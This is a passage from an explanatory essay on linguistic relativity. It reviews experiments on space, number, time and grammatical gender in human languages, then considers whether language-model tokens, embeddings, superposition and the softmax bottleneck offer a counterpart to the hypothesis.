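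In *Framing Whorf*, their reply to the 2011 experiments, Bohnemeyer and Levinson accept that result but deny that it bears on the weaker claim. People could solve the card task by remembering which dot was near their left hand, and Tseltal has words for that. It was also the easier condition, because people can feel where their hands are but have to keep track of the room as they turn.

Tseltal lacks a way to project the speaker's left and right onto something else, as in "left of the tree". Telling a figure from its mirror image seems to require this. Levinson and Penelope Brown found in 1994 that Dutch speakers could tell them apart reliably, but only one of 16 Tseltal speakers could be trained to do so. Thirteen still accepted mirror images as matches after instruction and practice. Reading may explain part of this difference, because anyone who learns to tell "b" from "d" gets a lot of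 practice with mirror images. Pederson and colleagues note that their Dutch and Japanese participants came from communities with more schooling.

Bohnemeyer and Levinson also cite a 2011 study by Daniel Haun and colleagues of Dutch speakers and speakers of Hai||om, a language of Namibia that relies on fixed directions. The researchers tried to train each group to use the other's system and failed. Hai||om speakers relied even more on fixed directions when they had to remember eight objects instead of three, which is hard to explain if they were only guessing what the experimenter wanted.

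### Which group needs explaining?

People who rely on left and right may be the ones who need a special explanation, although the debate began with the assumption that left and right are natural. *Reference frames in language and cognition*, by Bohnemeyer, Danziger and colleagues, compares eleven communities in which neither left and right nor directions based on the surroundings dominate when people talk about small objects. If memory simply followed speech, there would be no reason to expect either preference in memory. Yet in nine of the eleven, people remembered arrangements by their surroundings more often than by their own left and right.

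One explanation is that humans share with other primates a weak tendency to rely on their surroundings, and that some cultures override it. On this view, the Dutch and the Japanese are unusual. Language could override the tendency, but so could reading, streets or rectangular rooms. Benjamin Pitt, a researcher interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Combine Reference Frames to Orient Themselves*, points out that people in the Amazon look upriver for danger before they cross, much as city people look left and right at a road. In three decades of experiments with more than 7,000 participants, people in cities relied on their own bodies more than people in the countryside did.

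This makes some of the better-controlled comparisons less decisive. Levinson and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which Eric Pederson compared two groups of Tamil speakers in India. One group uses fixed directions in speech, and the other uses left and right. Their answers in memory tasks differed accordingly, even though the groups share a language and much of their culture. However, one group lived in villages and the other in a city, which may also have affected their answers.

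Speakers of a single language can also use more than one frame of reference. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the same people rely on their surroundings to describe and remember objects arranged from left to right, and on their own bodies for objects arranged from front to back. Left and right are easy to confuse, and this difficulty might shape both speech and memory without either causing the other.

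The correlation between speech and memory is therefore well established in communities that strongly favour one frame of reference, but the evidence that speech causes the differences in memory is much weaker.

### Keeping track of seven things

The Pirahã, a people in Brazil, have no words for exact numbers. In a study published in 2004, the psychologist Peter Gordon laid out small objects such as batteries and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number. They were accurate with two or three objects but got worse as the number rose towards ten.

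Their answers stayed close to the target, and the standard deviation grew in proportion to it, at about 15% of the target. If such errors follow a bell curve, people will be exactly right about 60% of the time with four objects and about 26% of the time with ten. Psychologists find the same proportional spread when people anywhere estimate a quantity without counting.

Gordon thought that Pirahã had words for roughly "one" and "two". In 2008, Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson showed Pirahã speakers ten objects and took them away one at a time. The speakers started using the supposed word for "one" when as many as six were left, so it probably means something like "few".

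Frank and colleagues then repeated Gordon's tasks with spools of thread and balloons. When the spools stood in a row, people could put a balloon next to each one, and they matched even large numbers almost perfectly. They made mistakes when they had to lay the balloons out in a different direction, or when the researchers first hid the spools or dropped them one by one into an opaque cup.

With the spools in view, a person can match the quantity without counting by checking that every spool has a balloon and that no balloon is left over. Once the spools are out of sight, the person has to remember the quantity, and "seven" is a very compact way to do that. If people needed number words to perceive a difference of one, the Pirahã should have failed with the spools in view as well. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities across time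 and place, and that they do not change the underlying perception of quantity.

The main objection is that the success may not be typical. In 2012, Caleb Everett and Keren Madora tested people in another village, who made mistakes with more than three objects even when the objects stayed in view. They suggested that the people in the 2008 study did better because they had previously had lessons using newly invented Pirahã number words. If they are right, the 2008 result may be weak evidence about people with no number words, although the lessons may also have taught people how to do matching tasks.

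In another study published in 2012, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues gave English speakers a verbal task that kept them from counting silently. The participants could still match objects one to one, but in harder tasks they estimated, as the Pirahã had. An equally difficult task without words did not have this effect. So even people who have counted all their lives have no exact sense of quantity that works without number words, as one would expect if the words are a tool.

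The Pirahã also differ from English speakers in much more than vocabulary. They have little use for exact numbers, which might explain both why they lack number words and why they do badly at the tasks. In 2022, Pitt, Gibson and Steven Piantadosi dealt with this problem by comparing people within one community, the Tsimane'. Some Tsimane' adults can count only part of the way through the number words, and how far they get varies. The researchers asked 30 of these adults to match quantities and worked out where each switched from exact answers to estimates. The adults answered exactly only within the range they could count.

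The researchers did not teach some Tsimane' to count and not others, and those who can count further may also have had more practice with quantities. The study is still much better evidence than a comparison between people in the Amazon and people in Boston. Pitt and colleagues conclude that language makes exact concepts of large numbers possible, which is a stronger claim than Frank and colleagues make. Both groups agree that people without a counting system have trouble holding on to "exactly seven". People can also use other symbols to represent exact numbers once they have learned them. The three men with aphasia who could still subtract relied on written numerals, and one of them could hardly produce a number word.

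### Whether Mandarin speakers think of time as vertical

English speakers describe time in terms of front and back, as when they look forward to the weekend or put a bad week behind them. Mandarin speakers do this too, but they can also use vertical terms, calling last month "the month above" and next month "the month below". In 2001, the psychologist Lera Boroditsky reported that these vertical terms affect how Mandarin speakers think about time, even when they are using English.

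Participants first judged a picture, such as one ball above another or one worm ahead of another. They then read an English sentence such as "March comes earlier than April" and decided whether it was true. Mandarin speakers answered faster after a vertical picture, and English speakers after a horizontal one. Boroditsky also taught some English speakers to talk about time vertically, who then showed the same pattern as the Mandarin speakers. This training was appealing because it could show that language itself caused the difference, rather than merely varying along with culture.

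In 2007, David January and Edward Kako reported six failed attempts to reproduce the effect in English speakers, and Jenn-Yeu Chen reported four failed attempts to replicate the difference between Chinese and English speakers. Chen also found that Chinese speakers use horizontal expressions for time more often than vertical ones, which undermines the linguistic part of the claim.

Boroditsky, Orly Fuhrman and Kelly McCormick replied in 2011 with a different task. People saw two pictures and pressed a key to say whether the second showed an earlier or a later moment than the first. When one key was above the other, Mandarin speakers were faster if the upper key meant "earlier", while English speakers showed no such difference. This supports the general idea that Mandarin speakers associate time with vertical space more than English speakers do, but it does not validate the original experiment.

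It also leaves open whether the words are responsible, because Chinese writing has often run from top to bottom. In a study published in 2012, Benjamin Bergen and Ting Ting Chan Lau asked people to put cards in order, for example a tadpole, a froglet and a frog. English speakers always went from left to right, and so did most people from mainland China, where writing also runs from left to right. People from Taiwan, who had grown up with much more vertical writing, were as likely to go from top to bottom as from left to right. The mainland and Taiwanese groups both spoke Mandarin, so its words for time cannot explain the difference between them.

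The words for space do not reliably predict how people picture time either. In Pormpuraaw, an Aboriginal community in Australia where people use fixed directions, Boroditsky and Alice Gaby found that people place the past in the east and the future in the west. The gestures of Yucatec Maya speakers show that they also tend to rely on fixed directions, but *No Metaphorical Timeline in Gesture and Cognition Among Yucatec Mayas* reports that they do not line time up with east and west, and suggests that relying on fixed directions may even discourage them from doing so. *Time and Space in Tzeltal* reports that Tseltal speakers sometimes talk about the future as uphill, but this pattern appears only weakly when they put events in order without speaking.

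### Long times and large times

Languages also differ in how they describe duration. Swedish and English speakers say that something took a "long" time, while Spanish speakers more often say it took "much" time. In 2017, Emanuel Bylund and Panos Athanasopoulos tested whether these expressions affect how long things seem to take.

Participants watched a line grow across a screen or a container fill up, and then reproduced how long it had taken. The final length or level was a misleading guide to the time, since two lines, for example, might grow for the same time but end at different lengths. Swedish speakers tended to think a longer line had taken more time. Spanish speakers were less affected by line length, but tended to think a fuller container had taken more time.

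The researchers then tested Swedish-Spanish bilinguals, using the Swedish or the Spanish word for duration as a prompt. The same people made the Swedish kind of error with Swedish prompts and the Spanish kind with Spanish prompts. This is good evidence against culture or schooling as the explanation for the difference between Swedes and Spaniards, since a person's upbringing doesn't change between sessions. Bilinguals might associate each language with different habits, but it isn't obvious which Swedish habit would make someone pay attention to the length of a line.

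Bylund and Athanasopoulos found a difference between Swedish and Spanish speakers only when the durations were hard to judge, and it disappeared when they removed the verbal prompts. So their languages' expressions for duration do not seem to give the two groups a permanently different sense of time. A word for duration may instead call up the idea of length or amount, which people use when they are unsure of the answer. Colour category names also seem to matter most when people are uncertain.

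### Keys, bridges and nouns with a gender

In German, the word for "key" is masculine and the word for "bridge" is feminine, while in Spanish the genders are reversed. Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips reported in 2003 that German speakers, when asked in English for adjectives to describe a key, gave words such as "hard", "heavy" and "jagged", while Spanish speakers gave words such as "golden", "little" and "lovely". For a bridge, German speakers said "elegant" and "slender", and Spanish speakers said "strong" and "towering".

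This became one of the most widely repeated findings about language and thought, though the researchers described it in a book chapter and never published it in full. The claim is also surprising, because grammatical gender carries very little information about objects. A Spanish speaker can learn that "bridge" is masculine without ever seeing a bridge, whereas a Russian speaker has to look at a colour to choose between *siniy* and *goluboy*.

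Anne Mickan, Maren Schiefke and Anatol Stefanowitsch tried to repeat the experiment in 2014. Speakers of German and Spanish did not choose more stereotypically feminine adjectives for feminine nouns. In a second, less direct test, the nouns did not help people recognise such adjectives faster either. The original report left out many details of the procedure, so it is hard to say why the results differed, but chance is a plausible explanation.

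A 2008 study by Stavroula-Thaleia Kousta, David Vinson and Gabriella Vigliocco examined the mistakes people make when they have to name things quickly, such as saying a related word like the name of a different animal. Italian nouns have a grammatical gender, unlike English nouns. When Italian speakers made mistakes in Italian, the wrong word had the same gender as the right one more often than expected from English speakers' mistakes. People who spoke both languages showed this pattern in Italian but not in English.

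If learning Italian had permanently made some animals seem more feminine, the same people should have made similar mistakes in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from the result that any effect of gender is temporary and depends on the language a person is using. Naming is a linguistic task, however, so the study can more readily rule out a large, lasting effect than measure a subtle one in wordless thought.

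In 2019, Steven Samuel, Geoff Cole and Madeline Eacott published a systematic review of 43 pieces of research with 5,895 participants. They found that support for the idea that grammatical gender affects how people think about objects depended strongly on the task, and that many of the positive results had equally good alternative explanations. In one common task, people decide whether an object in a cartoon should have a man's voice or a woman's. A fork has no features that suggest either voice, so Spanish or French speakers may use the noun's gender simply because it is the only clue available. Their choice would then show only that they know the noun's gender.

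People probably use such clues outside the laboratory too, for example when they write a story or draw a picture of Death. But this concerns how they decide to portray something as male or female. It doesn't show that a German speaker crossing a bridge thinks of it as more feminine than a Spanish speaker does.

### Why some findings lasted

The findings that held up tend to involve words that help with the task itself. The word "seven" helps someone remember exactly seven spools, so it makes sense that people who have the word do that task differently. Knowing that the noun is feminine doesn't help someone describe a bridge, and Mandarin speakers don't need the phrase "the month above" to know that March comes before April. An effect in these cases would require words to influence thoughts for which they have no use, and other laboratories have had the most trouble repeating such results.

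Small samples were a problem mainly when the expected effect was also small. Gordon tested only a handful of Pirahã speakers, but other researchers have repeatedly found the same difficulty with remembering quantities. The difference between Tseltal and Dutch speakers in the animal task was also large enough to detect in a small sample. A slight change in how fast people confirm that March comes before April can easily appear or disappear by chance in a sample of a few dozen people.

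Several of the better results disappear when people can't use words or aren't prompted with them. English speakers lose track of exact numbers when they can't count silently, and Swedish and Spanish speakers judge durations similarly when they aren't prompted with a word. This supports the version of linguistic relativity in which language affects a task while people are using words to do it. Memory for the direction of toy animals is a possible exception, since few people reported using words for it. But Pederson and colleagues did not add verbal interference to the animal task, and people's reports about their own thinking are a poor substitute for that test.

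Culture is hardest to rule out as an explanation in studies of space, because communities that use fixed directions also differ from Dutch cities in schooling, buildings and landscape. The strongest designs avoid such comparisons by testing the same bilingual people in two languages, comparing people in one community who know different words, or teaching people new words. These designs all have limitations. For example, testing bilingual people can reveal an effect that changes with the language they are using, but if learning Tseltal as a child permanently affected memory, the effect would remain when the person spoke Spanish. To detect a permanent effect, researchers would have to compare people who grew up in the same place with different languages, and such groups are hard to find.

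## How far tokens resemble words and embeddings resemble thoughts

Researchers can train two copies of the same language model on different texts, or on the same text split into different tokens, but they can't raise two copies of the same child in different languages. Comparing such models could avoid many of the problems with studies of people, if something in a model corresponds to a language and something else corresponds to thought.

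The simplest proposal is that the token vocabulary corresponds to a language and the activations correspond to thought. A model can read and write only tokens from a fixed list, just as a speaker has a limited stock of words, but between input and output it computes with vectors. On this analogy, linguistic determinism is the claim that a model can represent only the distinctions its vocabulary has tokens for.

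An embedding is more like a dictionary entry than a thought, although people sometimes compare embeddings to thoughts. A token has the same embedding in every context, so embeddings cannot separate the two meanings of "bank", or any other meanings that share the same token.

### Where the analogy fails

Tokens are often pieces of words, chosen for frequency rather than meaning. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives models poor building blocks for meaning, and that tokens should correspond more closely to the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "un-" and "happy".

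A model can spell out any word, so in this respect its vocabulary is more like an alphabet than a lexicon. The number of tokens therefore need not limit the number of concepts a model can represent, just as an alphabet of twenty-six letters doesn't limit English speakers to twenty-six concepts.

One vocabulary usually serves many languages. For example, Zimmerman and colleagues note that the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o includes Chinese tokens. If the vocabulary were the model's language, a model would use the same language when answering in Russian as in English, leaving no difference in language to compare. Two models trained on the same English text could also have different vocabularies. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that different models split the same text in different places, and that even small changes within one model family alter how they split simple sentences.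 By the analogy, these models would have different languages even though each could process the other's output without translation.

The analogy also leaves out grammar, which mattered more to Whorf than vocabulary did. A token list doesn't require a model to mark the past tense or to choose between *tú* and *usted*. If a model does these things reliably, it learned to from its training text, so that text is a better counterpart to a person's language than the token list is.

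### Room for distinctions that have no token

Even if the analogy is loose, one can ask whether the vocabulary limits what a model can represent. The argument that it does not goes like this:

1. An activation is a list of numbers that can vary continuously.
2. A continuous space has room for distinctions that no token names.
3. A model can therefore represent such distinctions.
4. So the vocabulary does not set a limit on the model's concepts.

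The first step is not strictly true, because computers store numbers with limited precision, but this hardly matters. If each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation can take 65,536 values (16 bits), there are 2^12,288 possible activations. Specifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes fewer than 16 bits in total.

The second step needs more support. A concept has to group things together, so a huge number of possible activations doesn't guarantee a huge number of concepts. Researchers usually look for features, which are properties of a text such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". They often assume that a model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation extends further in that direction when the feature is stronger. If every direction had to be at a right angle to all the others, GPT-2 could have only 768 features in a layer,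 far fewer than its number of tokens, and the argument would fail.

Superposition is a way around this limit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it as representing more features than there are dimensions. In their simplest example, a single number *h* stores two features that are each either present (1) or absent (0):

*h* = first feature − second feature

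Suppose the first feature is "mentions a dog" and the second is "is written in French". An *h* of 1 means the text mentions a dog, and −1 means it is in French. An *h* of 0 should mean neither, but a French text that mentions a dog also gives 0. If each feature is independently present in 1% of texts, about one text in 10,000 has both and is mistaken for a text with neither.

A later layer can recover the first feature by keeping *h* when it is positive and replacing it with 0 when it is negative. This operation, called ReLU, is common in neural networks. With features this rare, it recovers about 99% of the variation in each, while a layer that could only multiply *h* by a constant and add another constant would recover half.

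In two dimensions, five features can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through the case in which two neighbouring features are present. Their directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31, so measuring the first feature gives 1.31 instead of 1, which is a tolerable error. If the second feature is instead two corners away, at 144°, the measurement falls to 0.19 and the first feature almost disappears.

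Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions a layer needs if it stores *m* features, at most *k* of them are present at once, and a single dot product has to recover each one with little error. It is enough for the number of dimensions to grow in proportion to

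*k*² × log *m*

Squaring the number of features, say from a thousand to a million, only doubles this quantity, while doubling the number present at once quadruples it. A layer can therefore store an enormous number of features as long as any one text involves only a few of them, which seems realistic because most sentences are about only a few things.

The evidence from real models is less certain than the mathematics. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. *Representational Capacity* (2026) puts their number in the millions, far more than the model has dimensions. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

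The method is one reason for caution. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a long list. They choose the list's length, which partly determines how many features they find. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

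The usual tests are also poorly suited to finding concepts that have no name. Researchers often judge a feature by how well a description predicts when it is active, which favours features that are easy to describe. Such a feature can still have no token of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that many important concepts correspond to several tokens, and finds that most of the model's features lie outside the part of its activations linked to single tokens.

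### Capacity and use

Having room for a distinction does not mean that a model makes it. In training, the penalty for each prediction is

−log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that predictions minimise this penalty when they match the frequencies in the training text. If "blue" followed "the sky was" in sixty of a hundred occurrences, the ideal prediction for "blue" would be 60%. A distinction therefore reduces the penalty only if it helps to predict what comes next, either immediately or later in the text. If people described two shades of blue in exactly the same words and contexts, a text-only model would gain nothing by separating them, no matter how many dimensions it had.

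This limit comes from the text, not the list of tokens. A model can learn a distinction that has no word of its own if the distinction affects what people write. Barsalou's category of things to take from one's home during a fire has no token, but a model that groups these things together will better predict the rest of a list that starts with the children and the dog. A model trained on English can also predict better by separating light blue from dark blue, since English writers mention skies and navy uniforms in different contexts even when they call both "blue".

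Models can also contain information that they never use. Shi and colleagues describe work by Hänni and colleagues (2024) on suitable networks with one layer of random, untrained weights. For every pair of features, a simple calculation on the network's activations can show whether both are present. Nobody trained the network to represent those combinations, and it doesn't use them. So reading a distinction from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers also need to change the feature inside the model and check that its conclusions change accordingly.

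The fourth step of the argument is therefore right but establishes little. The vocabulary does not limit a model's concepts, but we cannot infer from this which concepts the model has or whether the vocabulary influences them. Such an influence would be the counterpart of linguistic relativity's weak form.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises results on simplified models, in which one part of the vocabulary scores depends only on which tokens can follow a given context. That part comes to dominate as training goes on. If the same happens in full-sized models, two contexts may become more alike inside a model partly because the same tokens can follow them.

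*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tested the influence of tokens more directly, using numerical reasoning. If the answer to a problem is 1234, a model with a token for the whole number has to work out all of it before writing anything, while a model with only single-digit tokens can begin with "1" and work out the rest later. Models normally use the same tokens for input and output, but this experiment varied them separately. Changing how the output was split into tokens affected the models' performance, the course of their training and their internal representations, while changing how the input was split made little difference.

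This looks somewhat like Slobin's "thinking for speaking", since what a model has to write next affects what it works out beforehand. But the two ways of writing 1234 have the same meaning, whereas *tú* and *usted* express different relationships. The experiment shows that the size of the output pieces matters, at least for numbers, but not that a vocabulary that divides up the world differently gives a model different concepts.

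### Tokens that can never come first

The vocabulary does impose a limit at the output, where the model has to turn its final activation into scores for tokens. Imagine a model whose final activation is a single number, *h*, and whose vocabulary has three tokens, "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot". Their output vectors are also single numbers, −1, 0 and 1, so their scores are −*h*, 0 and *h*. The softmax formula then gives these probabilities:

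| *h* | Scores | "cold" | "lukewarm" | "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

"Hot" has the highest score when *h* is positive, and "cold" does when *h* is negative. All three words are tied when *h* is exactly 0. "Lukewarm" never has the highest score by itself, and its probability never exceeds one third, so a program that always picks the most likely token could not be relied on to write "lukewarm".

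Although the model can't make "lukewarm" its first choice, it can still represent lukewarm tea with a value of *h* near 0. A layer that received *h* could treat values near 0 differently from large ones.

A second dimension solves the problem. If the output vectors are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), an activation of (0, 1) gives scores of 0, 1 and 0, so "lukewarm" gets the highest score. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, for a vocabulary of any size, two dimensions are enough to bring the most likely token's predicted probability as close as one wants to its correct value. If the output vectors are arranged around a circle, none of them lies between the others, so every token can get the highest score.

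A model can never give a token the highest score if the token's output vector lies inside the shape formed by the others, as 0 lies between −1 and 1, though adding a constant to the token's score can avoid this. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez explain this problem in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022). They searched seven language models and 143 translation models for such tokens, and found none in the language models and some in 13 of the translation models. Nearly all of these tokens were rare or garbled pieces of text.

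The toy model is an extreme case of the softmax bottleneck, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) described in terms of all the probabilities rather than just the highest. Imagine a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is the logarithm of the true probability that the token comes next. A model with *d* numbers in its final activation has to build every row as a weighted sum of the same *d* patterns. It can also add a constant to a whole row, because softmax ignores it. If the true table needs more than *d* + 1 patterns, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, however good its other layers are.

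Yang and colleagues suspected that real language needs far more patterns than models had. "North" often comes before "Korea" in news about international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American history, and there are countless such dependencies. They doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could produce them all. When they combined several softmax formulas to get around the limit, their model's perplexity on a standard test fell from 57.3 to 54.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

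Later work suggests that the bottleneck matters less than they feared. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts and looked for the best approximation to the true table that used only 2,560 patterns. This approximation came much closer to the real text than even the largest trained model did, so something other than the bottleneck must explain most of the trained models' errors. But those models made about 300 billion predictions in training, and it is unknown whether the result would hold for many more than 84,000 contexts.

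*The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even random output vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial obstacle in practice. The bottleneck probably affects the exact probabilities of unlikely tokens more than it affects what models write.

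Godey and Artzi argue that the more serious problem arises during training. Corrections to the model's scores for tens of thousands of tokens have to pass back through the output vectors, which have a few thousand dimensions at most. In the models they measured, this removed 95–99% of the signal. They also invented a trivial language in which every text repeats one symbol. A model with 576 dimensions learned it easily with about a thousand symbols but failed with 131,072, even though there were weights that would have solved the task.

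So the output layer can affect what a model learns to represent, as well as what it can write. But this effect depends on the ratio of tokens to dimensions, so it gives no reason to expect a vocabulary with *siniy* and *goluboy* to lead to different concepts than one of the same size with only "blue".

### When the cut falls in the wrong place

Token boundaries can change a model's output even when the text stays the same. According to *TREX* (2026), Lesci and colleagues estimated in 2025 that whether a piece of text is in a model's vocabulary can change the probability the model assigns it by a factor of up to seventeen.

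*Are you going to finish that?* (2026) studies what happens when a user's prompt stops in the middle of a token. Suppose a vocabulary has a single token for the Russian word *goluboy* and someone types "golu". During training, the model almost always saw the word as one token and rarely saw "golu" followed by "boy", so it may give that ending a low probability even though any Russian speaker would expect it. English speakers seldom cause this problem because they usually stop at the end of a word, where a token also tends to end. In languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, a token can run past the end of a word, so the prompt may stop inside a token even though the user finished the word. The study finds that this is common in ordinary use and makes the continuations significantly worse.

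Researchers can also split a string differently from the tokenizer's default, for example into single characters, and compare the outputs. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) did this and found that models are more robust to the change in some languages than in others.

These effects are real, but they are a poor counterpart to linguistic relativity. They are more like a reader stumbling over a badly hyphenated word than a speaker having different concepts. They matter mostly as a source of error. If a model makes different judgements in Chinese and English, the cause might be how its tokenizer divides the two scripts.

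### Models that read bytes

Some models read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of word pieces. A byte has only 256 possible values. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Russian letter takes two, so a single byte of *goluboy* written in Russian letters represents only half of a letter.

*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) reports that a 2024 study found that byte-based models can match token-based ones given equal computation, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. If a model's vocabulary limited its concepts, a model that reads bytes should have almost none. The finding is better evidence against such a limit than the argument about continuous spaces, because it concerns what models do.

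The models in that study, called Byte Latent Transformers, group bytes into patches for part of their processing. The patches vary in length according to how predictable the text is. Grouping saves a lot of computation because byte sequences are long. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a 200-token English sentence that becomes 1,000 bytes. It also cites evidence that an earlier byte model, ByT5, handles misspellings better.

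*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) is less positive, saying that byte-level models consistently struggle to match token-based ones in training efficiency and performance. It also objects to calling them tokeniser-free, since people designed the encoding that turns letters into bytes. The two assessments partly concern different designs. Models that group bytes recover some of the efficiency that is lost when every byte is kept separate. Researchers are still working on models that keep bytes separate, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) studies transformers that process individual bytes in every layer.

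A fixed list of word-like pieces is therefore useful but not necessary. Language can still influence a model without one, because a byte model trained on Russian still processes *siniy* and *goluboy* and has to predict which one comes next. Any effect those words have on a model could occur even if they weren't tokens.

### Testing linguistic relativity on a text-only model

Researchers can adapt the two-part schema for people to models by treating the training text, rather than the token list, as the language. The linguistic part stays the same. Spanish, unlike English, requires speakers to mark formality when they say "you". For the second part, researchers have to specify what "speaking Spanish" means for a model, since it could mean training on Spanish text or merely answering in Spanish. They also need an effect they can measure separately from the choice between *tú* and *usted*.

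The silent clips of greetings gave people a non-linguistic task. A text-only model cannot do such a task, because everything it takes in and puts out is text. Researchers can use a weaker substitute, a task in which neither the text nor the answer marks formality. For example, they could give a model a third-person story about two people, with no dialogue, and ask it to answer "1" if the two have met before and "2" if they have not. They can also examine the model's activations, which are not text, and change them to see what effect this has.

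The four versions of the hypothesis would then look like this:

| Version | Prediction for a model | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic determinism | A model trained only on English cannot represent formality as a Spanish one can | Look for a formality feature in the English model, and check whether changing it changes the model's conclusions |
| Lasting influence | Training on Spanish makes a model more sensitive to formality, even when nothing has to mark it | Train matched models on Spanish and on English, and compare their answers about the stories |
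| Influence only while words are in use | The difference disappears when the model cannot use word-linked representations | Suppress those representations while the model answers |
| Thinking for speaking | A model represents formality more strongly when it is about to reply in Spanish | Give one multilingual model the same message, ask for a reply in Spanish or English, and compare its activations before the first word |

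Determinism is the easiest to refute, because one English-trained model that represents formality and uses that representation would be enough. Thinking for speaking is the easiest to study, since any existing multilingual model will do. Influence while words are in use is harder to study, because suppressing part of a model's activations is not much like asking a person to repeat digits, and may simply damage the model. Researchers would need a control in which they suppress an equally large part of the activations that has no link to words, just as Winawer and colleagues used the grid task as a control.

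The claim about lasting influence on non-linguistic thought cannot be tested in its original form, because the model's task always involves language. The version in the table can be tested, but the Spanish model would have more information about formality than the English one. A text-only model learns about formality only from text, and Spanish writers reveal the relationship between two characters whenever one says "you" to the other. Studies of people mostly avoid this problem, because Spanish and English speakers can both see that a greeting is stiff. If the Spanish model did better, it might just have had better information, which would be one of Pinker's banal versions of the hypothesis, that people learn much of what they know by reading.

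Some researchers have used vectors from language models to study linguistic relativity, but mainly to learn about people. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) used embeddings trained on large collections of text to examine how speakers of different languages use nouns, following Boroditsky's claim about keys and bridges. The results were evidence against an effect of grammatical gender. This method uses the model to summarise what people wrote, so it doesn't matter whether the model has concepts of its own.

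*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) used word embeddings from two multilingual models to compare the relations between 196 basic concepts across 81 languages. These relations were more similar across languages for social and cultural meanings than for nature and motion, even though nature is much the same everywhere. They also differed more between less closely related languages.

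In terms of the schema, the study identifies no obligatory feature and measures concepts by how words are used, so it cannot show that a difference between languages causes a difference in thought. Wang and colleagues do predict that people's own judgements of meaning will also agree more across languages for social and cultural concepts, and this could be tested separately.

Researchers could test whether having to mark a distinction, such as formality, affects a model even when it gets no extra information. They could replace every "you" in English text with one of two invented words, one formal and one familiar, chosen only from clues earlier in the passage. One copy of a model would train on the altered text and another on the original. The first copy could work out the formality from the earlier text without the new words, but it would have to do so every time to predict them. If that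 copy then gave better answers about stories in which nobody says "you", the habit of marking formality would explain the improvement much better than extra knowledge would.

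## What can be learned about the world from text alone

A person who reads that swans are white can go and look at one, but a model trained only on text can check the claim only against more text. Language may therefore seem to shape such a model's concepts more than it shapes any person's. This argument has three premises: everything the model knows came through text, text records only what writers chose to put into words, and people can use perception to correct what they read or hear.

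The first premise is true of a text-only model, but a concept can be learned from language without depending on which language it was learned from. Most people know about electrons only from what others have told them, and this doesn't make an English speaker's concept of an electron different from a Russian speaker's.

From text alone, a language model can learn distinctions and similarities that no writer set out to record, such as the distinction between light and dark blue in English text. Similarly, writers call foxes, rust and sunsets red or orange but almost never green, which suggests that red is more like orange than like green.

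Researchers have long disagreed about whether what a model learns from text alone counts as knowing anything about colour, and Xie and Alanwar summarise the dispute. Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and text can teach a model many such relations. Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning", but researchers can measure how much perceptual structure a model recovers.

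### Colours, pitches and tastes

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that text-only models' representations of colour words partly match how similar the colours look to people. According to the paper, a complete match was unlikely because people's use of colour words depends on much besides perception. For example, English speakers use them in phrases such as "red tape" and "feeling blue".

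Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of stimuli in pitch, loudness, colour, taste, timbre and the sound of consonants. The models' judgements correlated with people's in all six cases. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart are close together although one is much higher.

Marjieh and colleagues call this result a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a better model might extract more. But they gave the colours as hex codes, which are numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could work out some of the similarities from the digits.

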